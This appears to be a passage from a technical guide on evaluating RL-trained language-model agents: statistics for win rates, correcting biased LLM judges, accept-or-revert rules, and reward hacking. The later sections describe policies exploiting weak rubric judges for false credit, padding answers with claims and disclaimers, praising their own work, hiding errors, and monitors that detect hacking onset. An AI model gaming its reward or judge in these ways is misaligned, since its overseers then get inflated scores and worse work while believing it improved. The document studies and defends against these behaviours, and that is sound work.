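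Two easy checks help explain the results. The first is to test the preference model on fresh pairs labeled by hidden tests or people, as described earlier. The second is to compare a policy with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this null test because the true difference is known to be zero, so a difference that keeps appearing means something is wrong with the measurement.

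### Controlling for length

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows how far length can inflate a win rate. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with three rounds of DPO. The first round used ready-made pairs. In the later rounds, a fixed preference model labelled new pairs of answers from the latest policy. The researchers then used AlpacaEval 2.0 to compare the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Preview's. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

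| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO on the first set of pairs | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

A team choosing by raw win rate would have picked the model trained without a penalty, which beat GPT-4 Preview on that measure. Its answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4 Preview's, and it fell behind when length was controlled for. Length doesn't explain all of its gain, since its length-controlled win rate still rose from 29.6% to 45.5%. But it did worse on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, two other tests of chat models, than after DPO on the first pairs alone.

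The penalty changes the DPO loss on each pair to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in ordinary DPO, $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the winner and loser in tokens, and $\alpha$ was 0.02. At the start of a round $m=0$, and the size of the update is proportional to one minus the sigmoid. That is 0.50 when the answers are equally long, 0.12 when the winner is 100 tokens longer and 0.88 when it is 100 tokens shorter. Training therefore learns less from wins by longer answers.

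The penalised model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.0% to 65.8%. Win rates on chat questions would not have revealed this drop, so the validation set should include some tasks with known answers, even when the team mainly cares about style.

A team can control for length in its own comparisons by fitting a logistic regression of the verdict on the difference in length, then using the predicted win rate at a difference of zero. For agents, this adjustment can remove part of a real improvement, since careful work leaves a longer record. It is best to report both the raw and adjusted win rates and give more weight to the hidden tests.

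### How many comparisons are enough

Near a win rate of 50%, the standard error of $n$ independent comparisons is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so an interval of plus or minus 3 points needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}070$$

That isn't enough to detect a 3-point advantage reliably. If the true win rate is 53%, the measured rate falls below 53% about half the time, and the interval then includes 50%. To detect the advantage 80% of the time, the team needs

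$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.50\times0.50} + 0.84\sqrt{0.53\times0.47}}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}180$$

Detecting a true win rate of 51% would take about 19,600 comparisons. Many useful rounds may achieve no more than a 51% win rate, so it can make sense to test after several rounds instead of after each one.

These numbers hold only if the comparisons are independent. If the team runs four comparisons on each of 270 tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of comparisons is $1{,}080/(1+3\times0.5) = 432$, and the interval is plus or minus 4.7 points. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, where accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Miller's clustered formula accounts for this correlation by adding up the errors within each cluster before squaring them. In the coding example,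 the cluster should be the repository if several bugs come from each one, though a dozen repositories are too few for the formula to be reliable.

### Comparing policies on the same tasks

For test results, the team should run both policies on the same tasks and look at the difference on each task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old policy solves 200 of 500 tasks and the new one solves 215. Treated as two separate samples, the results give a difference of 3.0 points, plus or minus 6.1. But the new policy solves 40 tasks that the old one failed and fails 25 that the old one solved, and the other 435 tasks have the same result for both. With $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses, the paired standard error is

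$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{w+\ell}{n} - \left(\frac{w-\ell}{n}\right)^2\right]} = 1.6 \text{ points}$$

so the interval shrinks to plus or minus 3.1 points. It still just includes zero.

The number of tasks needed to detect a difference $\delta$ with 80% power is, in Miller's notation,

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the policies, $\sigma^2$ is the average variance between one policy's attempts at the same task, and $K$ is the number of attempts per task. More attempts reduce only the $\sigma^2$ terms. In Miller's example, success rates range evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks and have a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. He sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9 and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 tasks if there is no variation between attempts.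 But under those assumptions $\omega^2$ is 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. With pass-or-fail results, you would need about 3,630 tasks with one attempt per task, or about 1,450 with four. Successive policies usually agree more than this. In the 500-task example, the result changed on only 13% of tasks, and at that rate one attempt each on about 1,130 tasks would be enough.

The paired results also show which solved tasks the new policy broke. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses such results to decide whether to keep a change to an agent's written instructions. It requires $w - \lambda\ell$ to be positive, where $\lambda \ge 1$ is the weight given to breaking a solved task relative to solving a new one. Among tasks whose result changed, the share of wins must also be significantly above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and the share of solved tasks that broke must stay below a limit.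 In the example, 40 wins and 25 losses just pass a one-sided 5% test with $\lambda = 1$ but fail with $\lambda = 2$. Compared with keeping every change that raised the average score, this rule broke fewer solved tasks in 19 of 20 settings and gave a higher final score in all 20.

If each policy attempts each task only once, a limit on broken tasks (those the old policy solved and the new one failed) has to allow for chance. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, a second run of the same agent will fail about 20% of the tasks it solved the first time. The null test measures this rate, and the team should compare the new policy's rate of broken tasks with it instead of with zero.

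### Choosing among many checkpoints

Training saves many checkpoints, and if we pick the one with the highest win rate on the validation set, that win rate overstates its quality. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as their opponent, and each gets 1,070 comparisons. If their errors are independent, the best will have a measured win rate of about 53% on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one looks significantly better than the opponent. Using the same tasks for every checkpoint makes their errors similar, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

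The safest approach is to choose the checkpoint on the validation set and measure it on tasks not used to choose it. If there are too few tasks for that, the team can use a stricter significance test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's procedure, which would require the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.0025. The correction has to count every checkpoint the team looked at, including those it dropped early.

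Reusing the same validation set every round causes a slower version of this problem, because the team tends to keep policies that happen to do well on those tasks. Replacing a fifth of the tasks each round would limit the effect. The team should then compare two policies only on tasks that both have attempted.

### Correcting the judge's labels with human ones

More comparisons don't remove a judge's consistent error, but the team can estimate it by having people label a random sample of the pairs, then subtract it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the corrected win rate as

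$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where $\hat Y$ is 1 if the judge prefers the new policy, $Y$ is 1 if a person does, $N$ is the number of pairs with only a judge's label, and $n$ is the number with both labels.

Suppose the judge prefers the new policy in 58% of 1,800 pairs. On another 200 pairs, the judge prefers it 57% of the time and people prefer it 50% of the time. Subtracting this 7-point difference gives a corrected win rate of $58 - 7 = 51\%$, so most of the apparent improvement was the judge's error.

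The correction is less precise than the 1,800 verdicts suggest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. The formula applies to a refined version of the correction that gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less accurate. If the judge and people disagree on a quarter of the pairs, $\rho^2$ is about 0.25 and the 200 labels are worth about 260, giving an interval of plus or minus 6 points. If they disagree on a tenth, the labels are worth about 485 and the interval is plus or minus 4.5 points. To reach plus or minus 3 points, the team would need more human labels or a better judge.

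Chen and colleagues tested the correction on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. In three of six combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate across 1,000 random splits of the data. Intervals from the better correction methods contained it about 90% of the time, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide when only 10% of the pairs (roughly 40 to 50) had human labels. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy as a judge also seemed to depend on the opponent. Its accuracy rates for the two possible correct verdicts summed to 1.43 for one opponent and 1.14 for another, compared with 1 for random guessing. A correction measured in one round may therefore be wrong for the next, so each round needs some new human labels.

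The correction is needed even when overall agreement is good. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect) led to false positives about 37% of the time. Bias can also hide an improvement. In a synthetic example scored out of 25, a judge that favoured long answers rated a new plain-writing prompt 0.08 points worse, but the corrected estimate was 1.43 points better. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition. The team has to choose the items to label at random and must not use them to tune the judge.

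The same idea can correct the labels used for training. Mixing a few human labels into the training pairs only dilutes the judge's bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, subtract the bias from the DPO loss instead:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j)-\ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

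The first sum is the ordinary loss $\ell$ on the pairs that only the judge has labelled, with $\hat z$ as the judge's label. The second sum is over the human-labelled pairs, and each term is the loss with the judge's label minus the loss with the human label $z$. The term is zero when the two labels agree.

The weight $w_j$ matters when the human-labelled attempts came from a different policy than the current one, which produced the judge-labelled pairs. It is the probability that the current policy would produce the two attempts in a pair, divided by the probability that the policy behind the human-labelled pairs would. Weighting requires overlap, meaning that any attempt the current policy is likely to make must have had a reasonable chance of appearing among the human-labelled pairs. This is hard to achieve with agents because their attempts are long. If the current policy gives each token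 of a 1,000-token attempt a probability 1% higher than the other policy does, that attempt multiplies its pair's weight by about 21,000, and one pair can outweigh all the others. It is much safer for people to label pairs from the current policy, which makes every weight equal to 1.

The method also assumes that people labelled the pairs independently and correctly, and that the Bradley-Terry model describes their preferences. Xia and colleagues offer a version without this last assumption, but it has to generate new answers throughout training. In the DPO version, when the judge and a person disagree, the correction pushes the policy towards the human label and never weakens, whereas the push in ordinary DPO weakens as the policy learns the label. A policy that can memorise a few hundred pairs could therefore move much too far on them, so some human-labelled pairs should be kept out of training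 to show when to stop.

In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct label on 20% of the pairs. On a summarisation task, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels won 65.0% of comparisons with reference summaries, the corrected version won 78.8%, and training on all the correct labels won 80.4%. Random flips are an easy test, though, because real judges make systematic errors. In a more realistic test on dialogue, a weak model supplied most of the labels and a stronger model stood in for people. The correction closed about 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and training on all the correct labels, compared with 90% for summarisation. The stronger model also judged the final answers. Xia and colleagues didn't train ordinary DPO on the human-labelled pairs alone in any of these experiments, so the results don't show how much the judge's labels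 added.

### Reading the two scores together

A score is flat only if the interval for its change excludes any change large enough to matter. If a score rises by 1 point with an interval from −4 to 6, the team can't yet tell whether the agent improved. To compare training scores, the team also has to score attempts from both rounds with the same frozen preference model, because updating the model can change its scale.

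| Training score | Reference score | What this suggests | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up | up | The round probably helped. | Check the length-controlled win rate, the result against the starting model and the tasks that broke. |
| up | flat or down | The policy may be exploiting the judge or the preference model, or the reference score may miss the qualities that improved. | Have people compare old and new attempts where the training score rose most. |
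| flat | flat | The attempts may be too similar to compare, the updates may be too small, or the policy may have reached its limit. | Count the groups with nearly equal rewards and measure how much the policy's outputs changed. |
| flat | up | The preference model may be missing a real improvement, or the reference result may be luck. | Repeat the reference measurement on new tasks, then test the preference model on fresh labelled pairs. |

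### When to accept a round and when to revert

Keeping every policy that raises the validation score can let in many that are worse. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested this rule on agents that edit their own prompts and tools, and about 46% of the accepted updates were inferior. Their statistical rule reduced this to 2.8% and had the highest average final gain of the rules they compared. The model's weights stayed fixed in these experiments, but their rule uses only scores, so it should apply to weight updates too.

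Their rule keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. In its simplest form, each task that only the new policy solves multiplies the score by $1+\eta$, each task that only the old one solves multiplies it by $1-\eta$, and the others leave it unchanged. The team accepts the new policy if the score reaches 20. When the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. With $\eta = 0.3$, 12 wins and no losses are enough, but 40 wins and 25 losses bring the score only to about 5. The full method can allow a small drop in performance, limits the share of bad updates across all rounds, and requires more evidence from tasks used in earlier rounds. The size of that last adjustment is an assumption, and the guarantee fails if it is too small.

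A simpler rule would suit most teams, provided they fix it before training starts:

1. After each round, compare the new policy with the last accepted policy on the validation set, using paired differences clustered by repository.
2. Accept the new policy if the interval for the reference score is entirely above zero, the length-controlled win rate against the starting model hasn't clearly fallen, and the policy doesn't break clearly more solved tasks than the null test does.
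3. Revert if the interval is entirely below zero or the policy breaks clearly more solved tasks.
4. In any other case, continue training for up to two more rounds, still comparing with the last accepted policy. If neither round passes, revert to that policy.

Step 4 lets small gains build up until the team can detect them. It also gives the team three chances to accept a policy by luck, so the intervals should be 98.3% instead of 95% to keep the total risk about the same. Comparing each round only with the previous one would be worse, because ten rounds that each lost half a point would all look harmless.

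Reverting a rejected round should restore the preference model as well as the policy, since the round may have updated both. The team should keep the rejected policy's attempts, have people or tests label a sample of pairs from them, and use those pairs in the next update of the preference model.

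## When the training score rises but quality does not

A training score can rise while the attempts get no better, either because the judge gives credit for things an attempt didn't do, or because the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important. These problems need different remedies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured them separately.

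They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from 2024, to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric. A judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and GRPO trained the policy on the weighted share of criteria its answer met. They used no preference pairs or preference model, so the judge's mistakes reached the policy directly. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

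The reference score came from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92.1% of both. Only the judges differ, so a gap between the training score and the reference score must come from how they apply the rubric.

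### Credit that the answers did not earn

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on 300 test questions per subject with its verdicts at the previous checkpoint. Let $N=1$ if the judge credits a criterion now but didn't before, and $J=1$ if all three panel members reject it. With $w$ as the weight of each criterion, the *exploitation rate* is

$$\frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

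The rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. In an invented example, a bug fix gains credit for keeping the old date formats (weight 3), running the tests after the last edit (weight 2) and readability (weight 1). All three panel members reject the credit for testing because the agent ran the tests too early. Only two reject the credit for readability, so it isn't counted as rejected. The rate is $2/6$, or 33%.

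| Subject | Weak judge, first to last checkpoint | Strong judge, range over training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

Under the weak judge, most of the credit the policy was gaining late in training was false. Under the strong judge, the rate of false credit showed no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak medical judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

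A rise in the rate of wrong credit is better evidence of reward hacking than the level of that rate. A policy that has stopped learning still gives slightly different answers each time, so some criteria will gain credit by chance, some of it wrongly. On the starting model's medical answers, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were wrong credits. If it credited a third of all criteria, nearly a third of its credits were wrong before training began. The rate under the strong judge, which stayed flat at 15–21%, could therefore be ordinary error rather than something the policy learned to exploit. A null test comparing two samples from the same policy would measure how much of the rate is ordinary error.

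The panel makes mistakes too. Measured against the verdicts of medical and science experts, its members reached a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, reached 80.2 and 80.1, while GPT-4o-mini was clearly worse, at 76.3 and 74.5. By this test the strong judge is as good as the panel, so when they disagree, the panel isn't necessarily right.

The policy trained under the weak judge still improved overall. In medicine, its reference score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% at step 250, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450, while the training score kept climbing. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say this drop erased a quarter of the gain, but their own figures put it at about a fifth. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 31.9% on HealthBench and stayed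 close to that.

### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The examples here are invented ones for the date parser.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion is "reproduces the crash and adds a test for it". The agent only reproduces the crash, and the judge passes it.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The criterion is "explains why the parser crashed". The agent writes that it corrected the leap-year check, and the judge fills in the explanation itself.
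- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The criterion is "tests 29 February in a year that isn't a leap year". The agent tests 29 February 2024, and the judge accepts it because the test is about leap years.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general limits of rubric judging. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 wrote the diagnosis of each error, a smaller GPT-5.4 model sorted the diagnoses into these categories, and the categories are broad enough that they could hide real differences between the judges.

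More than a third of the wrong credits came from compound criteria, which is one more reason to split them. Requiring the judge to cite evidence should help with the other two kinds. The study didn't test either change.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs the rubric but no judge. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each test question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

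$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

Here $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the answer's average log-probability per token with the rubric, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the same without it. If these are −0.5 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3. If training raises $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1. A gap near zero means that the policy now writes the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

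In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. The training score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint every time, so under the weak judge it was no help in deciding when to stop. The gap's timing is a more useful result than its correlation with the reference score. That correlation was 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, but any two measures that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly.

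The gap could also shrink if the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the weak-judge runs and found no decline. The panel scored those answers at 75–83% in medicine and 65–69% in science throughout. Even the untrained model scored 75% in medicine when it could read the rubric, about twice the trained model's best score without the rubric.

A more serious limit is that the gap only measures closeness to the rubric. Under the strong medical judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, while the answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

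### When the rubric leaves something out

To find those changes, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong medical run with the starting model on 500 questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their ratings show what had changed:

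| Rating from 1 to 7 | Starting model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as an invented claim, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

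Rubrics tend to list what a good answer should mention because that is easier than listing the many ways an answer can be wrong or padded. A rubric for the date parser might give points for a test, a comment and an explanation, but not deduct any for unrelated edits. An agent that adds all three and also rewrites half the module would then get full marks.

Mahmoud and colleagues say that this part of their analysis is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was essentially uncorrelated with the number of criteria met. These results are consistent with a policy that makes more false claims because it makes more claims overall. They don't show that optimizing for these criteria makes each claim less accurate. The direct test would be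 to change the balance of the rubric and retrain, which nobody has done yet.

The 78.4% also depends on the judges' prompt. The judges had no rubric for the individual question, but their prompt listed the qualities in the table and included an instruction to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. That instruction comes close to describing how training had changed the policy. A more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller majority, and only human readers could settle which answers were better.

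On HealthBench questions the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. That can't explain the ratings, because the policy had trained on the same rubrics as before and these judges never saw HealthBench's. Length may be a better explanation, since answers to these questions grew 1.7 times longer rather than nearly three times.

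Each configuration had only one training run, and every score in the main comparisons came from a model. The policies wrote chat answers rather than acting as agents. The study is good evidence that both failures occur, but its percentages aren't reliable estimates for another team's loop.

### Which weakness the policy finds first

In an ordinary run, nobody knows which of the judge's biases the policy is exploiting or when the exploitation started. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduce a known bias themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to a normal judge's score whenever an answer has a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum and tracked the normal score separately.

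They tried each feature on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit it in six of the eight cases. They dated the onset of exploitation to the first step where the bonus had noticeably raised the average score and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. To avoid relying on one definition of either condition, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The onset ranged from step 68, for blessings in health answers, to step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following task.

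The policy found a feature sooner if successful answers already tended to have it. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in the others, so ordinary training worked against it. Features that were about equally common in both kinds of answer began to rise sharply by step 116. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is worth checking elsewhere.

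*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests a rule for predicting, before training, which weakness in the judge a policy will exploit first. The rule multiplies how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted the right pattern in only six. The models were small, worked on mathematics, and had been trained to produce the patterns often enough to study. The reasoning should still carry over, because a policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes tries and that the judge sometimes rewards.

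For the date parser, the team could sample a few thousand attempts before training. If the agent praises its own work at the end of 2% of them and the judge wrongly rewards that 10% of the time, self-praise is rewarded in 0.2% of all attempts. If the agent hides an error in 0.5% of attempts and the judge accepts 60% of those, hidden errors are rewarded in 0.3%. Hiding errors is therefore more urgent to fix, even though it is rarer.

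Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It reads the tasks, rubrics, answers and scores, but isn't told which bias the researchers planted. It compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, and narrows down when it spread. Across the six runs, its best version was wrong by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the run with the format bonus, where the change was gradual. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, though, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A planted bonus worth half a point is also easier to spot than several weak biases at once.

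### How far a score can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard picture of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't afford enough human labels, so they used a large preference model in place of people to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller preference models on those labels, then trained a policy on the smaller models' scores. This let them compare the training score with the large model's score at every point.

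They measure how far training has moved the policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained policy's own answers, of the log of how much more probable it finds an answer than the starting policy did. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

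The left formula is for sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest training score, and the right one is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the preference model. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero by $d=4$, even though the training score keeps rising throughout.

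Larger preference models and more comparisons raised peak quality, while a larger policy overoptimised about as much as a smaller one. Penalising drift from the starting policy acted like stopping early. It changed how far training went but didn't improve quality at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The same curve appears in training without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula used for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. In those experiments, a length penalty changed the trade-off but didn't stop the decline.

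More recent work asks how many comparisons it takes to support a given amount of training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving the policy further adds nothing reliable. Extra data also helps slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by about 12%. Their tests, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the reference, fit the formula closely. But the theory assumes that someone chose the pairs without knowing which answers were good. A loop that collects new pairs from each improved policy breaks that assumption, and may do better.

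### Stronger judges and penalties for faults

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy for false credit. In the Scale AI experiments, it also reduced the damage that the rubrics didn't cover. In GPT-5.4's ratings without a rubric, the overall drop shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

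When choosing a judge, the team should check how often it wrongly credits criteria separately from how often it wrongly fails them. A wrong failure wastes some good work, but the policy can learn to produce work that earns wrong credit. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Mahmoud and colleagues considered but didn't use, wrongly failed only 1.0% of medical criteria but wrongly credited 37.1%.

Even a better judge can only score the criteria in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise faults, though they didn't test this. Their scoring formula already allows a negative weight for a fault and credits attempts that avoid it. Suppose the team adds "claims to have checked something it didn't check", with a weight of −3, to the date parser's rubric, whose other weights are 3, 3, 2 and 1. An attempt that meets every other criterion but makes a false claim scores $9/12 = 0.75$, the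 same as an honest attempt that skips the tests and is hard to read. If the team thinks the honest attempt is better, the weight needs to be more negative than −3.

A penalty criterion is saturated, and has no effect, until an attempt commits the fault. Some faults are also hard to detect. A judge can find a disclaimer by reading the answer, but it needs the correct facts to find a false claim. Penalties work best for faults that the team has seen in recent attempts and that leave evidence, such as an edit to an unrelated file.

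*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step.

### Telling excellent attempts from good ones

Training moves a policy towards the attempts with the highest scores, so mistakes among those matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for a simplified case. The true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and so is the training score $u$. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $u$, the best policy under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ has an average quality of

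$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives far more weight to high scores. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a score that matches quality exactly, the average quality is 0.90. Reversing the judge's ranking of the worse half of the answers barely changes this average, but reversing its ranking of the better half lowers it to about 0.60. The KL divergence from the starting policy is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect the drop.

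Their remedy is to write criteria from pairs of very good answers. GPT-4.1 compares the two answers that score highest under the current rubric and turns their differences into new criteria. It then rescores all the answers and repeats the process. For the date parser, two attempts might both fix the handling of 29 February and run the tests, but if only one checks the year 1900, that check becomes a new criterion.

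Qwen3-8B-Base scored 30.0% on HealthBench after training with the original medical rubrics. One round of refinement using a pair of answers from a weaker model gave 29.1%, and one using a pair from a stronger model gave 31.6%. Four rounds using answers from a varied set of strong models gave 35.1%. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

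The evidence that the policy improved is stronger than the evidence for why. On pairs of strong answers, the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% to 49.2% after four rounds, with ties counted as errors. Rubrics written using the more varied answers had slightly lower agreement, at 47.9%, yet they trained the better policy, so accuracy among the best answers can't fully explain the improvement. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and acted as the reference judge, so the HealthBench scores are better evidence than these agreement figures.

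The method needs answers better than the policy's own. Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. A team whose policy is already the strongest model it can use would have to pick the best of many attempts, and better answers become harder to find as the policy improves.

### Training without the judge

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, remove the judge from training altogether. A model scores much higher when it can read the rubric, by 31 to 46 percentage points in their tests. They use that version of the model as a teacher:

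1. The policy, which sees only the question, writes one answer.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the question, the rubric and that answer. At each token, it gives the probabilities of what it would have written next.
3. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's, token by token.

In self-distillation, no judge scores the answer, so the model has no verdict to exploit. Each token also gets its own correction, unlike in GRPO. On medical questions, self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points across four models and two tests, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On science questions, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points, respectively. Most of these results come from a single run, and Rezaei and colleagues treat differences of less than a point as a tie. Self-distillation also avoided the roughly one million judge calls that GRPO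 needed for the medical training.

With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, GRPO matched self-distillation in medicine and beat it in science, by 39.2% to 35.9%. So self-distillation is a good choice when the available judge is weak or too expensive, but a team with a reliable judge may do better using that judge with GRPO.

Removing the judge also leaves the rubric's omissions in place. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model check the factual claims in one policy's HealthBench answers:

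| Policy | Claims per answer | Share that were false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After GRPO with GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 45.1% |
| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |

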